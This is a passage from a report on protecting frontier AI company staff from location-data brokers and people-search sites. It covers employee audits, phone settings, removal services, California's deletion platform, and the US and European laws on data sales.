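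Asking also gives brokers new information. Eleven wanted the name of the researcher's employer, and 26 wanted the phone's advertising ID. An engineer who complies may give a broker a link between their name and phone that it didn't have. The law forbids brokers to use these details for anything except handling the request, but four added the researcher's email address to a marketing list. For staff with access to model weights, the small chance of a useful answer about location probably doesn't justify sending brokers their advertising IDs.

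The employee should see the results first and decide what to share. When Van Kempen and colleagues requested data, only the researcher who had sent the requests could read the replies, but the team still published figures on the kinds of data returned. A company can likewise work from totals, such as the number of its engineers whose home addresses are for sale, and look at an individual's results only if that person wants help.

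The searchers should destroy the detailed findings on a fixed date, perhaps after 90 days, and keep only the date of the audit and the categories of exposure. Ninety days leaves time to request deletion and check the result. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that since August 2026, brokers registered in California have had to process requests from the state's single deletion platform every 45 days, so a second search a week after the request would mostly find records that brokers still have time to delete. After the first audit, a yearly one is reasonable for most people, with an extra one when somebody moves house, gains access to model weights or becomes publicly known.

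### Who should do it, and for how many people

Employees may be more willing to take part if a contractor runs the checks, because the contractor can keep their private details from their employer. But the contractor then holds a list of frontier AI staff with their addresses and relatives. An in-house team avoids giving that list to an outside firm and knows which roles matter, but colleagues could then see the same details.

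Commercial searches are also less reliable than their reports suggest. He, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services*, had 71 people subscribe to one of four services that find and remove personal records. On average, only 41 per cent of the records a service found were about the right person. The service that claimed to cover the most brokers found the fewest records. When the study compared the broker lists of ten services in pairs, on average only about 21 per cent of all the brokers on two lists appeared on both. Most participants were students, who may have fewer records than a homeowner with children, so the error rates could differ for AI staff. Even so, a clean report from one contractor is little evidence about brokers it doesn't check.

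The company can pay for a commercial service whose results only the employee can see, while a small in-house team checks phones and handles the most sensitive roles by hand.

Sampling is enough to justify a budget. If 40 out of 50 randomly chosen employees at a company of 2,000 have a home address on sale, the true share is probably between about 70 and 90 per cent, and checking the other 1,950 would hardly change the decision. But a sample helps only the people in it, and it is poor at ruling out rare problems. If none of the 50 has a particular exposure, up to 6 per cent of the staff, or 120 people, could still have it. A team of 20 people who can copy the weights needs full coverage, because an attacker has to find only one of them. Access requests alone would take about 20,000 hours for the whole company, so covering everyone would have to rely on quicker checks.

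### Should a company buy location data to test itself?

Buying a broker's data is the most direct way to find out whether it includes employees' phones. Executives who doubt the risk may also take it seriously if they see a map of their own commute.

Buying the data also funds the industry that creates the risk. Even a file restricted to the company's own building would include many people who never agreed to a test, such as visitors, cleaners and other tenants, and it would track employees who had refused an audit. The company would have to secure all of this data. The broker would also learn from the order which buildings interest the buyer.

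A purchase is also unlikely to change what the company does, because it should tighten employees' location settings whether or not their phones appear in the file. Phones missing from one broker's file may be in another's. Journalists and regulators have already shown that such files include data on people who work in sensitive places, and an AI company has little reason to think its staff are an exception.

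A better test would be for a few volunteers to give their advertising IDs to a university team or newsroom that already holds a dataset, as the campaigner in Brussels did, and receive their own results privately. The company would learn only how many volunteers appeared in the data. This still uses bystanders' data, but nobody buys a new file and the employer doesn't receive one.

### How audits go wrong

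A finished audit can be more useful to an attacker than anything for sale. It brings together correct addresses, relatives and weak points, much like the alleged "target packages" on Palantir's staff. If the same file also records who can copy the weights, the attacker also learns whom to target. NPSA advises restricting a finished register of critical assets to people who need it. An AI company should go further and store the ranking of roles separately from the audit results on individual people.

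Another mistake is to leave out relatives because they don't work for the company. In one of GAO's hypothetical scenarios, a senior officer's spouse posts a photograph from a conference hotel, and their child plays a game on the officer's phone that can read its location and contacts. An audit of the officer's own posts would miss both. But an employee cannot consent for a partner, so the company should offer adult relatives their own audit and accept a refusal. Searchers may also find other people's private information accidentally. One broker's reply to van Kempen and colleagues contained seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number.

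Audits can also be too general to act on. The FBI gathered senior executives from every division to find its weaknesses to surveillance through everyday data. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), the group listed broad gaps in areas such as policy and training, but the list did not appear to account for specific vulnerabilities that the FBI's own counterintelligence division had already found. The FBI replied that the document was only an outline and began matching each known vulnerability to the plan. An AI company can avoid this problem by making a named person responsible for fixing each finding by a deadline, for example by removing an engineer's home town from the staff page.

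Companies may also wrongly conclude that no location data exist for an employee who isn't listed on people-search sites. An engineer who has been removed from every such site may still have a weather app on her phone that shares her location, including where she sleeps.

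## Reducing the data that phones and brokers release

Brokers can't sell location data that a phone never sends, so an employee who wants to be harder to find should start with the phone. Measures that prevent a location record from being created help more than those that only make it vaguer or harder to connect with the phone's other records. The measures below are listed roughly from most to least effective.

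| Measure | What it stops | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Delete apps that share location | All collection by those apps and the advertising code inside them | Data from other apps, and whatever the deleted apps sent earlier |
| Refuse location permission to the remaining apps | Coordinates from those apps | A rough location from the network address, and details of the phone |
| Switch off or delete the advertising ID | The easiest way to connect one phone's records | The records themselves, with other clues attached |
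| Limit background activity | Records from times when nobody is using the app | Records from whenever the app is open |
| Hide the network address | Rough location, and matching of phones on the same network | Coordinates from apps that have permission |
| Separate work and personal phones | Advertising collection on the work phone, if the company controls its apps | The personal phone, which goes to the same places |

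Deleting apps is the first step because one permission covers everything inside an app, including code the user never sees. The QR-code scanner and speedometer apps that EFF monitored are easy to give up, since a phone's camera reads QR codes and a car has a speedometer. Users can't reliably tell which apps share their location, and even BidMachine's documentation was wrong about it, so it is simpler to delete any free app that duplicates a built-in function or hasn't been opened for a month.

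For the apps that remain, the employee can refuse location access, allow it only while the app is open, or allow only an approximate location. A weather app works just as well if the user types in a town. A navigation app needs a precise location, but only during the journey. Allowing access only while an app is open also ends most background collection, and a phone that sends fewer records is harder to link to a person. However, the reporters in Brussels found officials' homes even in sparse data.

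Every app also has access to the phone's network address, which servers need in order to reply. The address usually reveals only a town or district, but a home connection often keeps the same one for weeks, so it can show which phones belong to one household. A virtual private network (VPN) replaces the phone's address with that of the VPN company's server. The company can then see which services the phone contacts, so a free VPN funded by advertising may leave the user more exposed.

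A mobile operator has to know roughly where a phone is to connect calls, so no setting hides the phone from the operator. None of these measures therefore stops an attacker who gets into the operator's records.

### Why location data from US bases stayed on sale

The US military's experience in 2026 shows that switching off the advertising ID alone may achieve little. In April, Central Command told legislators about its threat reports and admitted that phones issued by the Defense Department still had the ID switched on. In *Foreign Adversaries Are Using Commercial Location Data to Target U.S. Servicemembers* (2026), Senator Ron Wyden's office noted that two federal security agencies had for years recommended disabling it. Central Command could not turn off location sharing on the phones it manages until May.

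TechNadu's *Adversaries Exploit US Troop Geolocation Data via Ad Profiles* reports that the Pentagon's management software disabled "Personalized Advertising" but left "Ad Targeting Information" on and editable by users. *Troops' phones gave away location data to foreign adversaries* reports that Wyden's staff took this to mean the phones no longer showed tailored advertisements but still sent out their advertising IDs. An AI company's employees could easily confuse two such settings. On an iPhone, the switch for personalised ads affects only Apple's own advertising, and a separate switch controls whether other companies' apps can ask to track the user.

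The legislators asked the Pentagon to disable the ID on every phone it issues and to replace browsers such as Google Chrome with ones that track users less. The Washington Times (2026) reports that they also wanted a rule covering all phones brought onto bases or taken on overseas deployments, which would include personal ones.

By late summer the Army, Navy, Air Force and Special Operations Command had all confirmed in writing that they disable the advertising ID on government devices. The Air Force turned it off on its Windows and Android devices between 23 and 27 July. The Army told Reuters that the ID had been off by default on its phones since at least February, according to The Straits Times' *US military turns off ad trackers on devices* (2026). This appears to conflict with Central Command's answer in April, unless the two were describing different phones.

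Location data from military sites nevertheless remained on sale. In a letter of 4 September to the Pentagon's inspector general, Wyden and Harrigan (2026) offered three possible reasons:

- some parts of the military had not fully disabled the ID, or had done so only recently;
- brokers can now recognise phones from other information;
- all the data on sale comes from personal phones that service members and contractors bring with them.

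They asked the inspector general to look up military bases in location data that federal agencies had already bought, and to find out which phones the records came from. Nobody has publicly established which explanation is right. TechRadar's *US military troops can still be hit by targeted attacks* (2026) adds that data collected before the change remains for sale, which would leave troops exposed for a while even if no phone still shared its location.

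Withholding a phone's advertising ID from apps does not stop those with location permission from sending its coordinates, because the ID only labels a location record. Wyden and Harrigan call the ID the "primary bridge" between data from advertising auctions and data from SDKs, because it lets a broker combine both into one trail. On an Android phone whose owner has deleted the ID, apps that ask for it receive a row of zeros. An app on an iPhone also receives zeros unless the owner has let it track them.

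An engineer might delete her phone's advertising ID but still let two apps use her precise location. One app sends a record from her home at eleven at night, and the other sends one from her office the next morning. With the ID, a broker could see that both records came from the same phone. Without it, the records can still include the phone's model, system version and language. If there are 2,000 phones at the office and one in 50 shares her combination, 40 phones could match, and her mobile operator's name or a login that both apps use could narrow that down to one. Matching records this way takes work and produces errors, so many sellers of bulk data will not bother. Zach Edwards, who co-founded a company that sells privacy technology for advertising, told Reuters that disabling the ID should keep phones out of the bulk files that many vendors sell, but that more complicated tracking remains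 possible.

The data still on sale most likely comes from personal phones, because the military's measures hardly touched them. In May the Pentagon had no rule requiring troops to turn off location on their own phones, even in a war zone. The Army and Navy letters also mention software that manages work apps. On a personal phone, such software generally controls only those apps, so a soldier's games and weather app keep their permissions. Similarly, an AI company that lets staff read work email on their own phones could lock down every device it owns and still have hundreds of phones in the building that it does not control.

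### Fitness apps and cars

Running apps need precise location data, and many users publish their routes. In 2018, a public map of activity from the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases, without a broker selling any data. An employee can keep such an app but make activities private and hide the start and end of each route, although the app's operator will still have the full record.

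Many cars have their own mobile connection, so they can keep sending their location even if the driver changes the settings on their phone. Where a car is parked overnight can reveal where the driver lives, just as a phone's location can. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of selling drivers' precise locations without proper consent. Owners can often refuse data sharing in the car's menus or the maker's app, though they may lose features such as remote unlocking.

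### Asking people-search sites to remove a listing

Phone settings do not affect people-search sites, which compile their files from public records, social media and other companies' data. An employee can ask each site to remove a listing, but the process is slow and sometimes requires giving the site more personal data. According to Consumer Reports' *Data Defense* (2024), some sites require a driving licence number, and some require access to an email account that the person stopped using years ago. According to *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026), reporters found 35 brokers whose deletion pages contained code to keep them out of Google's results.

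Few people used to ask data brokers to delete their information. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* counted 145 brokers that told the state they had received no deletion requests, and another 130 that had received fewer than 100.

Companies sell services for removing personal data, and Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested seven of them between May and September 2023. It recruited 32 volunteers in New York and California, half homeowners and half renters. Four volunteers were assigned to each service, and the testers sent removal requests by hand for the remaining four. They then checked 13 well-known people-search sites after a week, a month and four months.

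| Method | Price per year, July 2024 | Listings gone after four months |
|---|---|---|
| Requests by hand | Free | 70% |
| Optery | $249 | 68% |
| EasyOptOuts | $19.99 | 65% |
| IDX | $139.92 | 40% |
| Kanary | $179.88 | 34% |
| DeleteMe | $129 | 27% |
| ReputationDefender | $99 | 6% |
| Confidently | $120 | 4% |

The services removed 117 of 332 listings, or 35 per cent, and every volunteer who used one still had listings at the end. Requests by hand removed 33 of 47, or 70 per cent, all within the first week. (One sentence in the report mentions three later removals, which would raise the rate to 77 per cent, but its tables and totals leave them out.) Results also varied by site, with PeopleFinders taking down 66 per cent of the volunteers' listings and CheckPeople 16 per cent. Calculated from the totals, the removal rate was 36 per cent in California, which had a privacy law, and 43 per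 cent in New York, which did not.

The test included only four people per service, which is enough to tell a good service from a useless one but not to tell Optery from EasyOptOuts. For 2,000 employees, Optery's tested plan would cost about $498,000 a year at list price and EasyOptOuts about $40,000, and the results don't justify the difference. The services might also have done better if the testers had given them previous addresses and answered their follow-up questions.

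The testers did not check whether deleted listings came back. One of them said in an online discussion titled *Consumer Reports* that they had lacked the time and money, and that although profiles do reappear, most had stayed deleted over the period they looked at. A newer and larger test by He and colleagues also found removal services largely ineffective. Only 41 per cent of the records in that test were correct, which suggests that a service reporting 50 removals may have removed many listings about strangers with similar names.

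He and colleagues also cite research in which deleting data from one site led to its deletion from connected sites. An employee with time for only a few requests should therefore start with sites that supply data to others. EasyOptOuts says that its requests to 134 brokers lead to removals from 42 more.

Removal services collect sensitive data themselves. Optery, DeleteMe and IDX all state in their privacy policies that they may transfer customers' information if the business is sold or merges. When Consumer Reports tested IDX, the link for confirming an email address did not use an encrypted connection. A company signing up all its staff should ask how long the service keeps their details, and should not tell the service which employees have access to model weights.

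### A worked example with 40 listings

Suppose an engineer has 40 listings, and a good service removes 65 per cent of them, leaving 14. If a quarter of the 26 removed listings return within six months, the engineer has 20 or 21, about half the original number. Another round would remove most of those that returned, because their sites have complied before, but it would probably not do much about the 14 on sites that ignored the first request. With one round every six months, the number would keep moving between 14 and about 20.

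How much this helps depends on who is looking. Someone who checks a single site at random is 65 per cent less likely to find the engineer just after the removal. For someone who checks every site, one listing with the right address is enough. Assume that each listing has a one in ten chance of showing the current address, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.9⁴⁰ = 98.5% with 40 listings

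1 − 0.9¹⁴ = 77% with 14 listings

Removing two thirds of the listings lowers a determined buyer's chance of finding the right address by only about a fifth. That estimate assumes the listings are independent, but brokers copy one another, so 14 listings could all repeat the same old address or all show the right one. Removal therefore helps most against an angry stranger who gives up after ten minutes, and some of the people who threaten AI executives may be like that. It offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service.

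### California's single deletion request

Californians can now send one deletion request to all registered brokers through the state's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP). CalPrivacy, the state privacy agency, opened it on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to start processing requests on 1 August. A request is free and takes less than ten minutes. By October, each request went to over 660 brokers, compared with the 13 sites in the Consumer Reports test.

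CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains how deletion requests are matched to brokers' records. The platform hashes each email address, phone number or other identifier, which turns it into a scrambled code. Brokers standardize their own records, hash them in the same way and look for identical codes. A broker that finds a match must delete the person's data, apart from some exempt information, and keep deleting it if the broker collects it again. Changing one character changes the whole code, so an old email address in a broker's file won't match a new one in the request. Employees should therefore enter old addresses and numbers as well.

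The advertising ID matters most for deleting location data, because a location file often has no names or email addresses, so a request without the ID may match nothing in it. *Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) Update* (Rosemblat and Andrusov, 2026) reports that only a third of the 345,000 requests made by mid-July included an advertising ID or the equivalent code for a car or television. Sending the ID through DROP is also safer than sending it to brokers one by one, because DROP sends them a hashed version, and a broker that has never seen the ID cannot work it out from the hash.

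An employee who deletes the advertising ID from a phone without first writing it down can no longer ask brokers to erase the history stored under it. The employee should therefore include the ID in the request to brokers before deleting it from the phone.

The platform had about 325,000 users in early July, 550,000 at the beginning of October and more than 600,000 by 24 November, according to *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* (Smalley, 2026). That is only about 1.5 per cent of Californians. Clym, which writes about compliance for businesses, says only about 30 per cent of brokers were processing requests in the first week, even though a broker can be fined $200 a day for each consumer whose request it ignores. By early October, brokers had reported at least one deletion for 99 per cent of users and 100 or more for 70 per cent, according to CalPrivacy's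 *DROP FAQ* (2026). The average in November was over 200 deletions per user.

The brokers report these numbers themselves, and independent audits do not begin until 2028. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, points out that a broker can correctly report a record as deleted while keeping exempt information, data it collected directly from the person, and backup copies it has not restored or used. Tobin writes for a company that sells a privacy app, but he quotes the state's regulations for each point.

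The result "record not found" can mean that the broker has nothing or that it lists the person under a different phone number. "Opted out of sale" means that the broker found several people connected with the same details, perhaps a couple who share an email address. The broker can no longer sell their data but may keep it, so someone who breaks into its servers could still steal the data.

DROP accepts only California residents, so an AI company's staff in London or New York need another method. Unregistered brokers do not receive the requests, and public records are exempt. The state's register is still useful to a company anywhere, because brokers must declare whether they collect precise location and whether they have sold data to or shared it with a foreign actor, a term that includes China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. A security team could use these declarations to choose which brokers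 to check by hand, though CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns of false entries.

### Records that nobody can recall

A broker can delete its own copy of a location history, but not copies it has already sold or files that have been stolen, such as those from Gravy Analytics. Changing a phone number or email address makes an old file less useful for contacting someone, but no less useful for finding their home.

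Moving house is the only complete remedy for a known address, but it is far too disruptive for anyone without a specific threat or an exceptionally sensitive role. It can also fail if the employee's phone keeps the same advertising ID, because the phone will appear first at the old home and then at the new one, revealing the new address to anyone who has both sets of records. The employee should delete the ID before first visiting the new home. Even then, a buyer could look for phones that are at the company's office by day and somewhere new at night, so restricting location permissions matters as much as deleting the ID.

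Property registers are public, and a deletion request doesn't change them. A trust or company can own the home so that a search for the employee's name doesn't find it. This works best for a new purchase, because transferring a house the employee already owns leaves the earlier deed in the register. The trust also needs a neutral name and a trustee with no obvious connection to the family. A mortgage, voter registration or delivery account can still link the employee to the address. A transfer may also affect tax, insurance and the terms of a loan, so the employee needs a lawyer. Renting avoids a deed, but Consumer Reports found no significant difference between renters and homeowners in how many broker listings were removed.

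Many American states run address confidentiality programmes, which give people at risk a substitute address to use in public records. These programmes mainly serve victims of stalking and domestic violence, so an engineer would not usually qualify just for working on a valuable model, but might if they were being stalked.

### Including the household

A partner's phone can undo most of the protection that an engineer gains from careful phone settings. Suppose these settings cut the chance that a broker's file includes a given phone from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. If only the engineer uses them, the partner's phone still has a 5 per cent chance of being included.

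| Who changes their settings | Chance that the file includes at least one phone from the home |
|---|---|
| Neither | 9.8% |
| Only the engineer | 6.0% |
| Both | 2.0% |

If only the engineer acts, about three fifths of the household's exposure remains. Removing only her listings also leaves her exposed, because a people-search page for her husband may give the address and name her as a relative. The company should offer the removal service and help with phone settings to every adult in the home, and let them refuse. Children's tablets and games need the same checks as phones. Parents who live elsewhere may want their listings removed too, especially if an attacker could use those listings to find the family.

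### Checking that it worked, and what it costs

A setting that turns off tailored advertisements can leave the advertising ID on, as it did on the Pentagon's phones. A company should therefore check the phones as well as its written policy. On a company-owned phone, a technician can install the company's standard apps and monitor what they send, as EFF did. The owner of a personal phone can check its built-in privacy report, which lists the apps that have recently used the phone's location.

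Listings that name the employee are easier to check. The employee searches for their own name before the removal, keeps a dated list of the results, and repeats the search after three months and again after six. The first repeat waits three months because DROP results can take up to 90 days to appear. The six-month search is meant to catch listings that have come back. A removal service's own report is not a substitute for these repeat searches.

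Confirming that a phone has disappeared from the location market is harder. If the owner has deleted the phone's advertising ID, searching for the old ID in a university's dataset will find nothing recent, even if the phone's coordinates are still on sale with other details. The better test is to check whether the data shows any phone at the employee's home at night. Only the employee should see the result, since it could also reveal a guest or a neighbour.

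The basic measures take little time or money. If each employee spent half an hour on phone settings and ten minutes on DROP, 2,000 employees would spend about 1,300 hours in total. A removal service at EasyOptOuts' price would add $40,000 a year. Nobody has measured how many threats these measures would prevent, but they require little, and attackers have committed violence before with only a home address.

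These measures also inconvenience staff. A VPN can slow a connection, some apps stop working properly without location access, and carrying a second phone is a nuisance. Dictating which apps employees may have on their own phones will also annoy them, and may lead them to hide what they use. Employers would do better to enforce strict settings on company phones, offer paid time and help with personal ones, and reserve trusts and moves for the few people whose access or public profile justifies the expense. Someone on a team of 20 who can copy the model weights may accept leaving a personal phone in a locker outside the most sensitive rooms, but a recruiter or office manager has little reason to.

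## What the law stops brokers from selling, and to whom

A law could stop brokers from selling anyone's records, whereas phone settings and deletion requests protect one household at a time. American federal law mostly just bars certain foreign buyers from getting certain kinds of data and leaves the rest of the trade legal. How much this helps an engineer at an AI company depends on who wants her data, how much of it they want, and whether the broker can identify the buyer.

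### The bulk data rule

In January 2025 the US Justice Department issued a rule to keep Americans' personal data from China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It took effect that April. The department's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) gives blackmail and espionage as reasons for the rule.

Under the rule, American companies may not knowingly sell the data it covers to these governments or to a "covered person". Broadly, a covered person is a company based in one of the six countries or at least half owned from there, a foreigner abroad who works for such a company or government, or someone who lives mainly in one of those countries. A sale counts as knowing if the seller should have known who the buyer was. The civil penalty can reach $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, and wilful offenders face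 up to 20 years in prison.

Most of the rule applies only to large quantities of data. The ban on selling precise location data, meaning data accurate to within 1,000 metres, applies when a seller's combined sales to the same buyer over 12 months cover more than 1,000 American devices. The Department of Justice regulation, *Access To U.S. Sensitive Personal Data And Government-Related Data*, sets the threshold at 10,000 people for health or financial data and 100,000 for linked identifiers, such as an advertising ID with an email address. Names linked only to home addresses, phone numbers and other contact details don't count.

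Licata (2026), who helped run the programme at the Justice Department, argues in *Closing the Front Door* that the danger to national security lies in large combined datasets, which reveal patterns that no single record contains. His argument explains why the rule has thresholds. But someone who wants to coerce an AI company's staff needs far less data. In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 employees, the broker's file covered about 150 devices from its building. The broker could sell those records to a Chinese ministry without breaking this rule. It could also sell a list of all 2,000 employees' names and home addresses.

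The rule restricts real-time bidding. An American advertising exchange that sends bulk data to advertisers based in China breaks it, so some of the transfers ICCL described in 2023 would now be illegal.

### The list of protected government sites

The volume threshold does not apply to location data from 736 listed areas. It is illegal to sell any of the six countries the location of even one phone inside those areas. The threshold also does not apply to sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government employees or contractors, including those who left within the past two years. This could protect AI policy staff who recently worked in government, but only if the broker markets the data that way.

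The government published the areas as coordinates without names. Mayer Brown's *DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) describes how the law firm used an AI system to identify all 736 and then checked a sample. Most are military sites, and California has 74, the most of any state. The firm mentions no AI company site, and there is no known public proposal to add one. Some areas extend beyond the bases, so an engineer could live or work inside one by chance.

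An AI company's offices would not obviously qualify. The rule limits the list to places where location data could reveal something about sites the federal government controls. One possible example it gives is a contractor's workplace where staff hold national security positions, so an AI office doing classified work might qualify. The department would probably have to widen the definition to protect ordinary AI offices.

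In a letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026), three legislators objected that the list omitted the White House, Congress and the CIA's headquarters. They proposed protecting the whole National Capital Region around Washington. This would incidentally cover AI companies' policy staff in Washington, but not their engineers in San Francisco.

Listing an office would remove an employee's workplace from the records that brokers could legally sell to the six countries. That would make it harder for a buyer to connect a phone to the company, but the data would still include the employee's home. Because the list is public, it could also draw attention to a building whose purpose the company keeps quiet. The legislators point out that a region-wide zone protects covert facilities without identifying them, and a zone covering a whole city would protect an AI company's offices in the same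 way.

### The foreign adversary act

Congress had already passed a law without a volume threshold. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act, in force since June 2024, bars data brokers from selling sensitive data about people in the United States to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to anyone those countries control. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement* notes that any amount of data can be enough to violate the act. It therefore forbids selling the records of the 150 phones, or of even one phone, to a Chinese ministry.

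The act also treats any information about a person under 17 as sensitive, which matters because an attacker may threaten an employee's child. Its ownership test is stricter than the one in the Justice Department's rule. According to Morrison Foerster, the act covers a company that is at least 20 per cent owned from one of the four countries. If a Chinese firm owned 30 per cent of a German company, the act would stop brokers from selling sensitive data to the German company, but the Justice Department's rule would not do so on ownership alone.

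However, the act covers only sellers that did not collect the data directly from the people concerned, so an app that sells its own users' locations can fall outside it. The Justice Department's rule does cover such an app, but usually only when the data comes from more than 1,000 devices. In a warning letter about the act, the Federal Trade Commission also does not name home addresses among the kinds of sensitive data (FTC, 2026).

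### Warnings, but few penalties

The Justice Department has done little to enforce its rule. It published guidance in April 2025, and Licata writes that the programme has "largely remained inert" since then. In August 2026 he was still calling for the first civil cases. The department estimated that the programme needed about $15 million a year, but the administration's 2027 budget request included nothing for it. By comparison, Congress authorised $150 million a year for a Treasury programme that screens American investment abroad. Licata helped build the Justice Department's programme and is clearly attached to it, but these facts are on the public record.

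The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the foreign adversary act and can seek up to $53,088 per violation. Its main public step so far was sending warning letters to 13 brokers in February 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *FTC Cautions Data Brokers Against Sharing With China, Russia* (2026) reports. The FTC wrote that the companies offered products revealing who served in the armed forces. It did not accuse them of selling these products to an adversary, and it told them that receiving a letter did not imply illegal conduct.

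Such sales may be happening. EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026) lists 33 brokers that told California they had sold data to, or shared it with, the four countries or companies based there. Seven later told EPIC, a US privacy group, that their entries were wrong. Some of the other 26 may also have filled in the form incorrectly, or sold data that neither law covers. An investigator could still start with those 26 without an informant.

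Private lawsuits might fill some of the gap. Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers are testing claims based on the federal rules on foreign transfers. California fines brokers, but often for failing to register. Rutan's *California Data Broker Developments* describes three penalties in August and September 2026, of $116,490, $52,400 and $36,400. The state's deletion platform reaches only registered brokers, but registration does not stop a broker from selling to a hostile buyer.

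### Orders against brokers and fines for phone companies

The Federal Trade Commission can also act against individual companies for unfair or deceptive practices. In 2024 it announced orders against the location brokers X-Mode, InMarket, Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla. The Gravy order bars the company from selling or using data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics, places of worship, schools and military sites, with exceptions for national security and law enforcement. The list of sensitive places does not include AI company offices. The Mobilewalla order would help an engineer more, because it also bars the company from selling data that reveals where a person lives and from taking part in advertising auctions just to collect data.

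Each order binds only the company it names. According to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026), about 110 brokers on California's register said they collect precise location, so the four orders do not apply to most of the market.

Phone operators also know where their customers are, and the largest American ones used to sell access to this information through intermediaries. A Missouri sheriff used one such service to track people without a court order. The sales became public in 2018, and in April 2024 the Federal Communications Commission fined AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and Sprint almost $200 million in total. The companies argued that the Constitution entitled them to a jury trial first. The dispute reached the Supreme Court, which ruled in June 2026. It concerned how the commission may punish operators, and their legal duty to protect customers' location data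 was not in question. Penalties this slow do not help people whose location data an operator has already sold.

### State bans and protected addresses

At least three states now ban the sale of precise location data to any buyer. Maryland's ban took effect in October 2025 and Oregon's in January 2026, and Virginia enacted one in April 2026. These laws would stop brokers from legally selling the data to a criminal or an extremist as well as to a foreign government. They protect people in those states, including policy staff who commute to Washington from the Maryland or Virginia suburbs, but not most engineers in San Francisco.

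State laws commonly define location data as "precise" if it places a person within a radius of about 1,750 feet. A phone's approximate location setting places it within about 1.2 square miles, a circle with a radius of roughly 3,300 feet, so a broker could still sell approximate records. In the census study described earlier, a typical worker shared both a home area and a work area of broadly that size with about 20 other people, few enough for a buyer who knows the employer to search.

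Other laws protect addresses, but only for certain occupations. New Jersey passed Daniel's Law in 2020, after the attack on Judge Salas's family. It covers current and former judges, prosecutors, police officers and child-protection investigators, and close relatives who live with them. They can demand that a company stop publishing their home address or unlisted phone number, and can sue for at least $1,000 per violation if it does not comply within ten business days. A similar federal law covers federal judges. An AI engineer has no such right unless she qualifies for another reason, such as living with a spouse who is a police officer.

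A state could add AI staff to the list of people its law protects, but it would have to decide who qualifies. Employees might need to prove where they work, and a broker that received the request would then learn their employer, which a hostile buyer would want to know. Brokers have also challenged Daniel's Law in court as a restriction on free speech. A right that covered every resident would not require AI staff to identify themselves, but brokers would probably challenge it on the same grounds.

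### Europe's stricter law

European data protection law gives frontier AI staff stronger formal protection than any law in the United States. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, treats a location trail as personal data even if it is linked only to an advertising ID. A company needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent, to collect the data and again to pass it on. People can demand to see their records and have them erased, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Britain kept a similar law after leaving the European Union.

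Yet more than seven years after the law took effect, brokers could still supply the movements of officials at the institutions that wrote it. The newest of the free samples that reporters used in Brussels dated from July 2025.

One reason is that the data pass through many companies between the app and the final buyer, and each can claim that the company before it obtained proper consent. National authorities also find it much easier to act against a well-known app than against a foreign broker with no office in Europe. Norway, for example, fined the dating app Grindr 65 million kroner in 2021 for sharing users' data, including location, with advertising companies. An employee who wants to use the right to erasure must first find out which brokers hold their data.

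### How buyers get round a ban

Laws that bar sales to particular buyers work only if the seller can recognise those buyers. The table applies the two federal laws to five ways of getting data about people in the United States, assuming no records come from a listed government site.

| What happens | Justice Department's rule | Foreign adversary act |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese agency openly buys location records for 150 phones | Does not apply below the threshold | Forbids the sale |
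| The agency buys 5,000 phones' records through a front company | Forbids the sale if the broker knew or should have known | Forbids the sale, but the broker may not realise it |
| An independent reseller in another country buys 5,000 phones' records and sells them to China | Allows the first sale if the contract forbids resale to the six countries | Does not forbid the first sale |
| An American extremist buys one engineer's home address | Does not apply | Does not apply |
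| A hacker copies a broker's files | Does not apply | Does not apply |

The Justice Department anticipated the use of front companies. In one of its examples, an American company tries to evade the rule by signing a vendor agreement that gives a foreign firm access to health data. The agreement is illegal because the company knows, or should know, that the firm is a front staffed mainly by covered persons. But one broker in the Duke study asked the buyers for little more than payment details. Punishing brokers for ignoring warning signs gives careless ones a reason to check, but a competent front company would try to hide them.

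The rule also normally treats a Russian or Chinese citizen who is in the United States as an American buyer. If the allegations against D'iu are true, his handlers could have had him place an order from California that looked domestic. Buying data for them would have illegally evaded the rule, but the broker might have had no reason to suspect it.

The rule relies on contracts to control resale by foreign customers. The American broker must make a foreign customer promise not to resell the data to the six countries, and must report a known or suspected breach within 14 days. But the broker will rarely see what the customer does with its copy. The legislators who wrote to the department in May 2026 called this a "huge loophole" and asked it to add countries with weak privacy laws to the list. Adding them would prevent some of these resales, but it would also block many ordinary businesses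 in those countries.

Restrictions on sales don't stop theft. In December 2024, the Federal Trade Commission announced an order restricting what Gravy Analytics could sell, and the company's breach became public the following month. The hackers claimed to have taken 17 terabytes of data, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. The order came too late to prevent the theft. Only rules that make companies collect less data or delete it sooner can help against theft.

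### Governments as customers

The US government is responsible for policing this market and also buys from it. Gravy's subsidiary Venntel sold location data to the Department of Homeland Security, the Internal Revenue Service and the FBI. The Justice Department's rule exempts official government business, and the Gravy order has exceptions for security agencies. Federal law broadly restricts foreign customers and leaves the supply alone, an approach regulators have a reason to favor because other agencies depend on the data.

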